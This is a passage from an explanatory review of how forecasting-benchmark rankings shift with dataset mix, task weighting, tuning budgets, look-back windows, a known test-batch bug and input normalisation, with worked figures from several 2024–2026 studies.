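*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) tests this on TimesX, a benchmark with 190 variables to forecast, built for models that combine time series with other kinds of input. The researchers drew 20 random subsets at each size (10 variables, 20 variables and so on up to 190) and computed each model's average error, a geometric mean of normalised MASE, on every subset. With 10 to 40 variables, the size of most existing benchmarks of this kind, each model's scores covered a very wide range, and the ranges of different models overlapped heavily. As the subsets grew, the ranges narrowed and the ranking stabilised.

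Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from this. The researchers drew variables without replacement, so every subset of 190 is the full benchmark and the ranges shrink to zero there, however unstable the benchmark itself is. The overlap between models' ranges at small subset sizes also exaggerates the uncertainty, because each range is calculated separately. Paired comparisons, like those on fev-bench, would separate the models with fewer variables.

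*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, by Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), mainly uses scores for 35 methods on 112 time series classification datasets. In time series classification, a model assigns a label to a whole series instead of forecasting it. The paper compares the ranking from a small subset with the ranking from all 112 datasets, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

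They tried random subsets and several methods of choosing a varied subset. The "farthest-first" method described each dataset by its statistical features, started with the most unusual dataset, and kept adding the one least similar to those already chosen. With five datasets, their best method reached a correlation of 0.95. The typical method needed five datasets to reach an average correlation of 0.90, and 11 to reach that level even in unlucky draws.

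A high correlation over 35 methods is weak evidence of which method ranks first, though, and careful selection improved the overall order more reliably than it identified the leader. Averaged over subsets of 2 to 20 datasets, random selection had a correlation of about 0.92, and the best farthest-first variant had 0.95. Their mean reciprocal ranks were only about 0.63 and 0.62. In its usual form, this measure averages scores of 1 when the true leader stays first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. Another farthest-first variant did better, at 0.76.

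*BenchScope* (2026), an analysis of a language-model leaderboard, reports a more extreme example of the same pattern. The leaderboard averages six tests for 4,576 models. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, give nearly the same ranking (a correlation of 0.96), so the average counts one ability twice, as it does with the ETT datasets. Removing MMLU-Pro barely changes the overall order but moves the leader to fourth place. When the researchers weighted the six tests randomly instead of equally, the leader changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models came first at least once.

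### What the large benchmarks contain

Benchmarks with 50 or more datasets escape the simplest form of cherry-picking, because the author of a new model can't choose the list. The organisers still choose it, and their lists differ a lot. One is TIME, a benchmark of 50 datasets from Qiao and colleagues. Shchur and colleagues count the datasets in each domain for TIME, GIFT-Eval and their own fev-bench:

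| Domain | TIME | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 4 (8%) | 16 (29%) | 26 (27%) |
| Nature | 16 (32%) | 9 (16%) | 5 (5%) |
| Cloud computing | 3 (6%) | 8 (15%) | 20 (21%) |
| Transport | 4 (8%) | 7 (13%) | 7 (7%) |
| Economics | 14 (28%) | 6 (11%) | 10 (10%) |
| Healthcare | 3 (6%) | 5 (9%) | 8 (8%) |
| Retail | 6 (12%) | 4 (7%) | 20 (21%) |

Nature and economics together make up 60% of TIME, 27% of GIFT-Eval and 16% of fev-bench. Being unusually good at weather and macroeconomic series would therefore improve a model's average score far more on TIME than on fev-bench.

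The benchmarks also differ in sampling frequency. In GIFT-Eval, 28 of the 55 datasets are hourly or daily, and only seven are monthly, quarterly or yearly. TIME has nine monthly datasets but no yearly ones. fev-bench has 22 hourly datasets and six with one reading per minute, a frequency the other two lack.

Some datasets also count more than once in the average. GIFT-Eval draws its 97 tasks from 55 datasets, and a dataset with three horizons has three times the weight of a dataset with one. If all 42 extra tasks came from datasets with three horizons, 21 datasets would supply 63 of the 97 tasks. Shchur and colleagues kept such repeated tasks out of fev-bench, arguing that they are correlated and add little information.

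Their argument has a limit, because a second horizon can reveal something new about a model. On the same six datasets, DLinear was the worst of four models at 336 steps and the best at 720. The objection to GIFT-Eval's approach is that it gives extra weight to data that allow several horizons, which are likely to be long series with frequent readings, whether or not anyone cares more about them.

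fev-bench has its own repetition, from sampling the same source at several frequencies. The ETT data appear at 15-minute, hourly, daily and weekly intervals, and so supply four tasks. Data from the Texas power grid operator ERCOT also supply four, and sales and transaction data from the retailer Favorita supply six. Grouped by source, with the 15 cloud-monitoring tasks as one, the 100 tasks come from about 40 sources.

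Different benchmarks share sources too. In *It's TIME*, Qiao and colleagues trace much of the data in later benchmarks to the long-horizon suite and the Monash archive, a public collection of forecasting datasets, and criticise recent benchmarks for mainly reassembling old data. Shchur and colleagues took some of their datasets from GIFT-Eval, though they say 40 of their 96 have rarely or never been used to test pretrained models. When the same model leads two of these benchmarks, the second result therefore partly repeats the first.

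### Balancing by kind of series

Domain labels may be the wrong thing to count. Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *QUITOBENCH*, argue that two traffic series can differ more from each other than a traffic series differs from an electricity series. They sort series by three measured properties instead, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Trend strength is high when long-term drift explains most of the variation that remains after removing the regular cycle.
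- Seasonality strength is the equivalent for the regular cycle.
- Forecastability is high when a few frequencies account for most of the series' variation, and close to 0 when the series resembles random noise.

A value above 0.4 counts as high and anything else as low, which gives eight types of series. Xue and colleagues found that 50.7% of the series in GIFT-Eval were low on all three, half had fewer than 200 time points, and 95% had fewer than 1,000.

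Series length matters because some models benefit from a long history. On the group's own data, the three pretrained models had an average MAE of 0.455 with 96 past steps, compared with 0.343 for five neural networks trained on the data. With 1,024 past steps, the pretrained models did better, averaging 0.245 against 0.299. This advantage can't appear in a benchmark whose series have only 200 points.

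Economic and financial series are the most common type in GIFT-Eval, but they have a modest effect on the headline rank because the benchmark averages over tasks and these series come from only six of its 55 datasets. They do dominate the count of series and the scores within a few tasks, so Xue and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that the most common type of series dominates the average.

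Their alternative, QuitoBench, uses records of traffic to software services at Alipay, the Chinese payment platform. It has 1,290 test series, about 160 of each type, each at least 5,900 steps long. CrossFormer came first among ten models, with an average rank of 2.86. It is a Transformer with about 1 million parameters that the group trained on the data. The pretrained Chronos-2, with about 100 million parameters, was second at 3.36.

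The results by type show where that lead comes from:

| Seasonality | Trend | Forecastability | Chronos-2 MAE | CrossFormer MAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | High | 0.163 | 0.165 |
| High | High | Low | 0.353 | 0.356 |
| High | Low | High | 0.197 | 0.199 |
| High | Low | Low | 0.235 | 0.239 |
| Low | High | High | 0.349 | 0.180 |
| Low | High | Low | 0.628 | 0.600 |
| Low | Low | High | 0.207 | 0.154 |
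| Low | Low | Low | 0.397 | 0.370 |

Chronos-2 is slightly better on all four types of series with a strong cycle, and CrossFormer is better on the four without one. Nearly two thirds of CrossFormer's overall lead in MAE comes from a single type, series with a strong trend, a weak cycle and high forecastability. That type gets an eighth of the weight because the designers weighted all eight types equally. Someone who forecasts electricity demand, which has a strong daily cycle, would conclude from the same table that Chronos-2 is slightly better.

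Equal weights keep one common type of series from dominating the average, but they give rare types more influence than they would have in most people's work. QuitoBench also covers only one company's internet traffic. Its ranking still agrees fairly well with the ranking on the datasets from the long-horizon suite plus a set of highway sensors (a Spearman correlation of 0.865), and CrossFormer is first on both. Part of that agreement comes from weak models, such as the two statistical baselines, which finish far behind the rest.

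Weighting can change a ranking even within one dataset. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested forecasts for 1,887 business customers of an online marketplace over 67 months. When they scored forecasts of the market total, the company's existing method ranked second of 19, and no rival was demonstrably better. When they scored each customer separately, the same method ranked 23rd of 25. The total depends mostly on large customers, while the separate scores count every customer equally.

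### Does a broad benchmark escape the problem?

Shchur and colleagues checked whether the domains and frequencies with the most tasks drive the ranking on fev-bench. They recomputed the scores with the same total weight for every group, so with G groups, a task in a group of n tasks gets the weight 1 / (G × n). When the groups are the seven domains, each of the five nature tasks counts for 2.9% of the score and each of the 26 energy tasks for 0.55%, instead of 1% each. They did the same for six frequency groups, with all intervals shorter than an hour in one group and quarterly and yearly data in another.

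These are the average win rates on the scaled quantile loss, in percent. The first eight models are pretrained. TFT (a neural network) and CatBoost (a decision-tree method) train on each task, and the statistical ensemble combines several classical methods.

| Model | Every task equal | Every frequency equal | Every domain equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronos-2 | 91.4 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| TiRex | 83.3 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
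| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 80.2 |
| FlowState | 73.3 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.5 | 69.1 | 71.8 |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7 | 70.6 | 68.8 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 67.5 | 64.1 | 67.3 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 67.0 | 65.8 | 67.5 |
| TFT | 51.4 | 45.5 | 48.7 |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5 | 52.7 | 47.6 |
| CatBoost | 34.4 | 31.8 | 33.0 |
| Seasonal naive | 19.7 | 19.4 | 19.8 |

Shchur and colleagues describe the ranking as nearly identical under all three schemes. The top four places are identical, which is good evidence that Chronos-2's lead doesn't depend on the large number of energy, retail and cloud tasks. Below them, there are three swaps between neighbouring models under equal frequencies and one under equal domains.

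One of these swaps would matter to a user deciding whether to train a neural network or use classical methods. TFT is 6 points ahead of the statistical ensemble with equal weight per task, but 7 points behind with equal weight per frequency. Weighting by frequency raises monthly, quarterly and yearly data from 17% of the score to a third. Such series are often short, which leaves a neural network little to learn from. Which approach scores better therefore depends on the mix of frequencies, even in a benchmark of 100 tasks.

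The check also covers only tasks already in fev-bench. Under equal domain weights, nature gets a seventh of the total, but its five tasks come from only two sources, a weather station and an Italian city's air-quality sensors. TIME has 16 nature datasets, and reweighting fev-bench can't show how the models would do on those.

Part of the ranking changes on fev-bench-mini, a subset of 20 of the full benchmark's 100 tasks that Shchur and colleagues chose to be representative. Chronos-2 is still first, but TabPFN-TS moves from fourth to second by skill score, with 47.6% against 44.0% for TimesFM-2.5 and 43.4% for TiRex. By win rate, TiRex stays second.

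QuitoBench tests the ranking on data from outside fev-bench. Chronos-2 is again the best of the three leading pretrained models, while TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex are again close together but in the opposite order (average ranks of 4.21 and 4.36). TiRex's large lead over PatchTST, a trained network, does not carry over. On fev-bench, TiRex wins 83.3% of its comparisons and PatchTST 45.9%. On QuitoBench the two have almost the same average rank, and PatchTST has the lower MAE, 0.299 against 0.322. For QuitoBench, Xue and colleagues also tuned PatchTST's hyperparameters separately for each combination of look-back window, horizon and input mode, so the datasets are not the only difference between the two benchmarks.

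## How much does the ranking depend on tuning effort?

Whoever chooses the hyperparameters of a neural network in a benchmark may try one combination or several hundred. Extra tuning may partly explain why PatchTST matched TiRex on QuitoBench. Elsewhere, differences in tuning have reversed the order of the leading models.

### How a search works

Brigato and colleagues began by choosing the values each hyperparameter could take, called the search space. They allowed look-back windows of 96 to 512 steps, layer widths of 16 to 512, 1 to 5 layers, and learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1.

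In each trial, the search software picks one combination from that space, trains a network with it and measures the error on the validation set. Brigato and colleagues allowed 40 trials per search. Their software, Optuna, starts with random combinations. It then divides the finished trials into a better and a worse group, and proposes combinations that are common in the better group and rare in the worse one. To save time, it also stops unpromising trials early, in this study after as few as three passes through the training data.

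The researchers kept the hyperparameter combination with the lowest validation error, trained the three final networks with it, and only then computed errors on the test set. Picking the trial with the lowest test error would make a model look more accurate than it is, as would reporting only its best seed.

The study's total of just over 3,500 networks is consistent with one hyperparameter search per model and dataset. The searches would take 5 models × 14 datasets × 40 trials = 2,800 networks, and the final runs add 840, for a total of 3,640. If the study did this, each model used the same hyperparameters for all four horizons of a dataset.

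### More trials, lower errors

Suppose two teams enter the same model under different names and tune it by random search, one with 40 trials and the other with 15. Each of the 55 trials is equally likely to be the best, so the first team gets the lower validation error 40 times out of 55, or 73% of the time. Part of that advantage usually carries over to the test set.

Tuning budgets differ between published comparisons. *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (2024), which introduced the pretrained model Moirai, tuned each of its four neural-network baselines with 15 random trials. According to Brigato and colleagues, the TFB comparison tried up to eight settings per model. The BasicTS+ team tuned each model until it did at least as well as in its original paper, so the target depended on how much effort the original researchers had put into tuning.

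*A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) used only five tuning trials for each model, asset category and horizon. The paper argues that financial series are so noisy that a long search would find settings that suit passing market conditions and fail on the test set. That worry is reasonable, but five trials cover very little of a search space. Optuna's first ten trials are random by default, so a five-trial search ends before the guided part begins.

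An equal tuning budget also doesn't suit all models equally well. *ML-IAM v1.0* (2026) trained networks and decision trees to imitate large simulations of the economy, energy use and climate. The best validation score last improved at trial 7 for TFT, trial 10 for the decision-tree method XGBoost, and trial 31 for LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. If each model had been limited to ten trials, only LSTM would have ended up with worse settings.

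The paper concludes that more trials would be unlikely to change the selected settings. This doesn't follow for a random search. Unless the search has nearly exhausted the possible combinations, doubling the number of trials has a 50% chance of finding a better one, no matter how long ago the last improvement came. (The improvements do tend to get smaller.)

The search method matters too. *TRACE-CASH* (2026) compared seven search methods on 41 forecasting tasks, with 200 trials each. Random search had the fourth-best average rank over the first 75 trials but the worst over the remaining 125, while SMAC3 rose from fifth place to a tie for second.

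Like a larger tuning budget, a wider search space gives more chances to find a good setting for a model. *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (2026) defined separate ranges for each family of models. It varied the number of blocks, filter sizes and other parts of the complex networks, but did little architectural tuning of DLinear or of AR1, which predicts from the previous value alone. Neither has much architecture to vary, so some of this imbalance is unavoidable.

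### Identical settings for every model

Using the same settings for every model avoids these problems and takes much less effort. However, it favours whichever model happens to suit those settings, even though it looks neutral.

Wang and colleagues ran the long-horizon datasets in TSLib both ways. Brigato and colleagues reprint the average MSE of the top three models, among them N-BEATS, a network from 2020 built from simple fully connected layers:

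| Model | Same settings for all | After a search for each model | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iTransformer | 0.342 | 0.317 | 7% |
| N-BEATS | 0.371 | 0.313 | 16% |
| PatchTST | 0.373 | 0.305 | 18% |

The hyperparameter search reverses the ranking. PatchTST's error drops by 0.068, more than twice its 0.031 gap with iTransformer before the search. Brigato and colleagues note that the TSLib study leaves out details of the search, so readers can't check whether all three models had the same number of tuning attempts.

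Tuning can also improve simple models a lot. On the Weather dataset at the 96-step horizon, earlier papers reported an MSE of 0.195 or 0.196 for DLinear with shared settings, and 0.176 after tuning. Brigato and colleagues got 0.198 with shared settings and 0.168 after a search, a reduction of 15%. Their four-horizon averages on Weather for tuned versions of DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer are within 9% of each other. A paper that leaves DLinear untuned could therefore report a gain over it that comes entirely from a difference in tuning.

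The paper that introduced TimeMixer also used both policies. With shared settings, TimeMixer had the lowest MSE on 93.8% of tasks, which matches 30 of 32. After a search for every model, its share fell to 81.2%, or 26 of 32, with PatchTST winning most of the tasks it lost. In Brigato and colleagues' search, TimeMixer had the lowest average MSE on only one of the seven long-horizon datasets, ETTh2. Their table lists identical errors for TimeMixer on ETTm2 and Electricity, so one of those entries is probably a copying mistake. A team that tunes both its own model and its rivals has an incentive to tune its own more thoroughly.

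Rivals can also do worse than they should because the range of settings ends too early. *CometNet* (2025) reports the MSE of the new model and three rivals at four layer widths:

| Model | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CometNet | 0.396 | 0.391 | 0.394 | 0.393 |
| TimeMixer++ | 0.628 | 0.632 | 0.595 | 0.474 |
| iTransformer | 0.720 | 0.663 | 0.601 | 0.631 |
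| PatchMLP | 0.870 | 0.709 | 0.657 | 0.591 |

iTransformer beats PatchMLP at the three smaller widths and loses to it at the largest. PatchMLP and TimeMixer++ both have their lowest errors at the edge of the table, so an even larger width might have helped them further. CometNet is far enough ahead that this may not change the winner, but the order of the other three depends on where the table stops.

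### The look-back window

The look-back window often has a larger effect than the choice of model. Ait Yahia and colleagues averaged the published results of CycleNet, a small model that learns a repeating cycle and forecasts what remains after subtracting it. These are its MSEs over the four horizons for three window lengths:

| Dataset | 96 steps | 336 steps | 720 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
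| ETTh1 | 0.433 | 0.416 | 0.430 |
| ETTm1 | 0.386 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| Weather | 0.255 | 0.242 | 0.238 |
| Electricity | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.157 |
| Traffic | 0.486 | 0.421 | 0.406 |

On Traffic, the longest window lowers the error by 0.080. That is more than twice the 0.032 gap between the best and worst of six models that another team ran on Traffic with 720 steps each. Traffic has a weekly cycle of 168 hours, which a 96-hour window doesn't cover. On ETTh1, though, CycleNet does best with 336 steps, and 720 is almost as bad as 96.

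Different types of model need different amounts of history. Channel-independent models, such as PatchTST and DLinear, forecast each channel from its own past, while channel-dependent models, such as iTransformer, read all the channels together. In *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) ran 20 trials for every combination of model, dataset and horizon, with windows of 96, 192, 336, 512 and 720 steps to choose from. A window of 96 steps was best only 11% of the time for channel-independent models, whereas 96 or 192 steps was best 55% of the time for channel-dependent models.

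A fixed input window of 96 steps, the most common choice in the literature, puts channel-independent models at a disadvantage. With tuned windows, Abdelmalak and colleagues found that PatchTST had the best average rank of ten model variants on seven datasets, 2.14, compared with 5.86 for iTransformer. Some runs on Electricity and Traffic ran out of memory, so they filled those gaps with tuned results from the TimeMixer paper. They also found that on Weather at the 96-step horizon, Crossformer is well ahead of TimeMixer with a 96-step window but behind it with a 336-step window, even with the other settings tuned for each window.

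PatchTST's lead is specific to these datasets. The group used the same tuning procedure on six simulated chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum, whose channels strongly influence each other. On those systems, the channel-dependent Crossformer came first with an average rank of 1.50, PatchTST averaged 5.17, and DLinear came last with 9.83.

Two careful searches can still disagree. These are the MSEs on ETTh1 from the two studies, averaged over the four horizons:

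| Model | Brigato and colleagues | Abdelmalak and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PatchTST | 0.414 | 0.422 |
| iTransformer | 0.424 | 0.511 |
| DLinear | 0.474 | 0.423 |

Both groups tuned every model and chose settings by validation error. Yet DLinear is clearly the worst of the three models in Brigato and colleagues' study and nearly ties for first in Abdelmalak and colleagues' study. iTransformer's error is 21% higher in the second study than in the first, and only PatchTST's result is about the same in both. Abdelmalak and colleagues allowed windows of up to 720 steps, while Brigato and colleagues stopped at 512, which may explain part of DLinear's improvement. Abdelmalak and colleagues also trained for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 15. Other differences in the code could matter too.

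Some papers tune the window only for their own model. According to Abdelmalak and colleagues, IRPA's developers tried windows of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 steps for their method but kept all its rivals at 96. More recent papers often search over long windows for every model. *ReNF* (2025) describes 336, 512 and 720 steps as the standard choices. This list omits the short windows that were best for channel-dependent models more than half the time, so it may disadvantage iTransformer and Crossformer, two of the models *ReNF* compares against.

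One argument for a fixed window is that it tests which design makes the best use of the same information. Another is that some users have little history to give a model. But the same number of steps covers different lengths of time on different datasets. 96 steps is four days of data on ETTh1, one day on ETTm1, and only 16 hours on Weather.

### Searching over the design itself

Researchers often leave some choices out of the tuning search because they treat them as part of the model. One such choice is whether all series share the same parameters or each also has some of its own. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) ran leading models both ways in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* and found that this choice alone could reverse their order.

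Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *TIMERECIPE*, went further and searched over the building blocks of the networks. They varied whether to normalise each input window, whether to separate the trend from the seasonal pattern, how to turn the input into tokens, which of three types of network to use, and whether to relate time steps or channels. This gave over 100 combinations, including the basic designs of PatchTST, iTransformer and DLinear. They ran more than 10,000 experiments.

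In 92 of 102 scenarios, the best combination was not an existing model. On average, the best combination had a 5.4% lower error than the best existing model and ranked 13.66 places above it. In one traffic scenario, the best combination had an MSE of 0.714, while iTransformer finished seventh with 0.739.

Much of this would happen by chance in such a large search. The paper's partial list matches six combinations to existing models. If the order of 100 combinations were random, one of the other 94 would come first 94% of the time, and the best of the six would finish about 13 places behind the winner on average. The reported figures are close to this, at 90% and 13.66 places. If the list is nearly complete, the existing designs did about as well as six combinations picked at random. A user would probably gain less than the 5.4%, because Zhao and colleagues seem to have picked each winner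 by the same errors they report, and a user would have to choose before seeing the results.

They also built a tool for making that choice. It uses a dataset's properties to predict how well each combination will rank, without training any networks. On one unemployment dataset, PatchTST had the lowest error of the existing models, with an MSE of 0.099. The tool's first two suggestions did better, at 0.095 and 0.090, but its third was 32% worse, at 0.131, so a user would still need to test them.

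### Choosing a model for each GIFT-Eval task

Teams on GIFT-Eval now tune at the level of the whole benchmark by choosing a different model for each of its 97 tasks, even though pretrained models, which can forecast new series without further training, should make tuning less important.

Thierry and Rochet (2026), in *TW3Cast*, describe such a system. It draws on six public pretrained models, plus versions that they fine-tuned (trained further) on the benchmark's training data. A fixed table determines what handles each task:

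| What makes the forecast | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| One fine-tuned model | 16 |
| An average of several models, at least one of them fine-tuned | 32 |
| An average of the original models | 22 |
| The winner of a tournament between the models | 27 |

This table was filled in using a backtest, which means forecasting a recent part of the training data as if it were the future. Each task had roughly 100 to 600 windows. A fine-tuned model was included only if it beat the tournament winner in the backtest.

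On September 14, 2026, TW3Cast was third of 130 entries by average MASE rank, with 19.4. The best of its six models when run alone was a version of Toto, in 23rd place with 33.8. Chronos-2, the leader on fev-bench, was 44th with 47.2. The other seven entries in the top eight were all agentic systems, and six of them had average ranks between 19.2 and 22.7.

The improvements behind this jump were small. When Thierry and Rochet used the tournament for all 97 tasks, the average rank was 38.0. On the 70 tasks where the final system uses fine-tuned models or averages instead, the median reduction in error was 2.0%. The reported averages imply that this moved the average rank on those tasks from about 45 to about 19. With 130 entries, many of them nearly tied, a small but consistent gain moves an entry up dozens of places.

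The system could easily have exploited the test data, which is public. Someone who picked the best of the six original models for each task by its test error would have beaten TW3Cast by more than 10% on 30 of the 97 tasks. Thierry and Rochet took several precautions against this kind of selection:

- They made every choice on the backtest and froze the table before running the system on the test windows.
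- To set the rules for choosing, they picked models on older backtest windows and scored those picks on newer ones.
- In the tournament, a model that had trained on the same series had to beat the best general model by at least 12%, because its backtest score was flattering.
- When two models were nearly tied, they compared probabilistic accuracy or averaged the models, since a narrow win on a backtest is often noise.

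Readers can recompute the ranks from the released files, but they have to trust that the team followed these precautions when selecting models. The fine-tuned models and averages beat the tournament on 69 of the 70 tasks, a very high success rate for choices based on a noisy backtest. Even a team that never looks at its own test scores can use the public leaderboard to choose its starting models. Thierry and Rochet acknowledge that their thresholds depend on GIFT-Eval's mix of domains and frequencies, and that the backtest works only if the near future resembles the recent past.

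A user with a new series can't reuse the table, because its choices apply only to those 97 tasks. They would have to run the tournament on their own history and could then fine-tune a model if they had enough data. The single pretrained models on the same leaderboard need neither step, so the gap between 19.4 and 33.8 partly reflects how much work each entry requires from its user.

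## How much does the ranking depend on preprocessing and evaluation code?

Two careful hyperparameter searches for iTransformer on ETTh1 produced errors that differed by 21%, and differences in the preprocessing or evaluation code are one possible reason. The best-documented mistake in such code is in the step that feeds the test windows to the model.

### The missing last batch

A network processes windows in batches, groups that pass through the GPU together. When the number of windows isn't a multiple of the batch size, the last batch is short, and a setting named "drop last" discards it. This does little harm in training, because the software shuffles the windows before each pass, so it discards different ones each time. Test windows stay in date order, so the discarded ones are always the latest.

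The code released with Informer, a Transformer from 2021, discarded the last incomplete batch of test data, and many later projects inherited this setting. ETTh1's four test months contain 2,880 hours, which give 2,161 windows at the 720-hour horizon. With a batch size of 32, the software fills 67 batches and discards 17 windows. With a batch size of 512, it fills four and discards 113. Only those 113 windows include any of the last 113 hours of the test period, so the score omits nearly five days of data.

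The same arithmetic for all four horizons gives these numbers of discarded windows:

| Horizon | Test windows | Batch size 32 | Batch size 128 | Batch size 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96 | 2,785 | 1 | 97 | 225 |
| 192 | 2,689 | 1 | 1 | 129 |
| 336 | 2,545 | 17 | 113 | 497 |
| 720 | 2,161 | 17 | 113 | 113 |

At the 336-hour horizon, a batch size of 512 discards about a fifth of the test windows, because the fifth batch is 15 windows short of full and is dropped. Larger datasets lose a smaller share. ETTm1 has 11,425 test windows at the 96-step horizon, and a batch size of 512 discards 161 of them, or 1.4%.

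Discarding windows changes the score only if they are easier or harder than the rest. If the 113 windows had twice the average error, the reported MSE would be 5.5% too low, and if the 497 windows did, it would be 24% too low. *SparseTSF* (2024), which introduced a forecasting model with about 1,000 parameters, reports that this mistake significantly improved scores on ETTh1 and ETTh2 at large batch sizes but mattered little on other datasets. The latest windows in ETTh1 and ETTh2 are therefore probably harder than average.

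The mistake can also change the order of models, because each team chooses its own batch size and a small model can use a larger one on the same GPU. *Generative Pre-Trained Diffusion Paradigm for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2024) avoids this for its small model by setting the batch size to 2,161 on ETTh1, so that all the windows at the longest horizon fit in a single batch.

*TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) documents the problem, and the developers of FITS, a small model, also documented it. *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) avoids it in its experiments. SparseTSF's developers published a second results table without it.

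The effect is hard to isolate from published scores. SparseTSF reported an average MSE of 0.394 on ETTh1 with a 720-step window, while its code still contained the mistake. Another team later ran the official code and got 0.406, which is 3% higher. But the later run was also 3% worse on Electricity (0.168 against 0.163) and 2% worse on Traffic, where the last batch should matter much less, so something else must have differed between the two runs. Even so, a 3% shift is large for ETTh1, where the best three models in the later team's comparison scored 0.403, 0.404 and 0.406.

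In September 2026, Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the test code of 16 official repositories for forecasting models, along with TSLib. Five still discarded an incomplete last batch by default: FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch. Amplifier's developers had updated their repository in March 2026, two years after the problem became known. A sixth, RTSF, has had no updates since before the first reports. S-Mamba is also set to discard an incomplete last batch, but it tests one window at a time and so loses nothing.

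xPatch's developers kept the mistake on purpose and say so in their instructions, which also point to corrected results. Their reason is that the published scores of rival models contain it too. That makes the comparison fairer within their own table, but a reader who sets xPatch's default scores beside corrected ones from another paper gets a misleading ranking. This is easy to do by accident, since, as Moretti and colleagues note, researchers often copy rivals' published scores instead of running the models again.

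### Scaling with training statistics

Other differences between codebases are legitimate choices. On the long-horizon suite, evaluators scale each channel using statistics from only the training months, so that the test months don't influence the model's inputs.

Suppose a channel averaged 20 in the training months, with a standard deviation of 5, and then rose to about 40. Its standardised values in the test period are around 4. Such inputs were rare or absent in training, and a network that learned to forecast values near zero may forecast a return towards the old level.

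The training statistics also determine how much each channel counts in the score. If a channel's standard deviation in training is 5, a forecast that misses by 2 units has a standardised error of 0.4 and a squared error of 0.16. If the standard deviation were 2, the same miss would give a squared error of 1, over six times as much. A channel that varied little in the training months and much more afterwards can therefore dominate a dataset's average.

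### Normalising each window

Many recent models add a second step called reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN. It uses the mean and standard deviation of the look-back window itself:

normalised window = (window − window mean) / window standard deviation

forecast = window standard deviation × model output + window mean

For example, a window with the values 37, 40, 43 and 40 has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 2.12, so the model receives −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0. A training window with the values 17, 20, 23 and 20 gives exactly the same input. The model can use what it learned from data around 20, and RevIN then shifts the forecast up to the level around 40.

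RevIN works less well when the level changes within a window. If the first half of the window is near 20 and the second half near 40, the mean is 30, which matches neither. RevIN also removes the window's level, which could be useful for forecasting. If a level of 40 is a brief spike that will soon fade, the normalized window looks the same as one from a normal period, so the model can't use the high level to predict the fall.

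Models normalise their input windows in different ways. NLinear subtracts the last value of the window, SparseTSF subtracts only the mean, and RLinear uses RevIN with two extra learned parameters per channel. According to Ait Yahia and colleagues, SparseTSF's developers found that normalisation matters on ETTh1 and ETTh2 but has little effect on Electricity and Traffic. When a benchmark compares a model that normalises its windows with one that doesn't, part of the gap comes from normalisation, and the size of that part depends on how many of the datasets drift.

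Toner and Darlow (2024) proved in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* that several popular variations on the linear model are equivalent to ordinary linear regression with a few extra inputs. DLinear, for example, splits the window into a smooth trend and a remainder, multiplies each by its own matrix of weights and adds the results. Because the split is itself a linear operation, the whole calculation is the same as multiplying the window by one matrix.

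A computer can calculate the exact solution to an ordinary regression directly, without repeated training steps. Toner and Darlow found that this exact solution forecast better than the trained models in 72% of their test settings. Moretti and colleagues' results fit this. When they gave every series its own weights, DLinear and exact regression had the same MSE to three decimals on all four of their datasets (e.g. 0.184 on Electricity). If two such linear models rank differently on a leaderboard, the cause is more likely to be their training than their design.

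### Smoothing and regularisation

The exact solution also lets researchers change the preprocessing without any effect from training. Ait Yahia and colleagues did this on eight datasets using ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They gave the regression 720 past steps, subtracted each window's mean and chose the penalty strength on the validation set.

In one experiment they smoothed the input. Any window can be broken down into waves that complete one cycle per window, two cycles, three and so on. A low-pass filter keeps only the slowest waves. A window of 720 hours contains 30 days, so the daily pattern is a wave with 30 cycles, and its finer details are in waves with 60, 90 and more. These are the MSEs on ETTh1 at the 720-hour horizon:

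| Slowest waves kept | MSE |
| --- | --- |
| 16 or fewer | 0.71 |
| 32 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 0.45 |
| 128 | 0.432 |
| All | 0.434 |

A filter that removes the daily cycle raises the error by more than 60%, and one that keeps 128 waves doesn't raise it on this dataset. On Electricity and Traffic, the regression was 4–13% worse with 128 waves than with all of them, because the daily patterns there have sharper peaks. On Weather and Exchange, the difference was within 1%. FITS has a built-in filter of this kind, so its place in a ranking depends on the cut-off its user picks and the datasets in the average.

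Normalisation can't fix every difference between the validation and test periods, as results on Exchange show. At the 720-day horizon, the regression's MSE was 0.916. When Ait Yahia and colleagues allowed a wider range of penalties, a stronger one did best on the validation set, but the test error rose to 1.10. Repeating the last known value would have given 0.810. Subtracting the window mean handles a change of level, but here the best settings for the validation period seem to have been wrong for the test period. Searching more widely can therefore worsen a team's score on a benchmark that includes Exchange, and with only one test period it's hard to tell whether that would happen again.

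### Series-specific parameters

Moretti and colleagues studied choices that are harder to see from outside. Their conference slides describe a loop in which one paper reports a new best model and the next dismisses it. They suspected that researchers were crediting new network designs with gains that had other causes, so they changed existing models one thing at a time.

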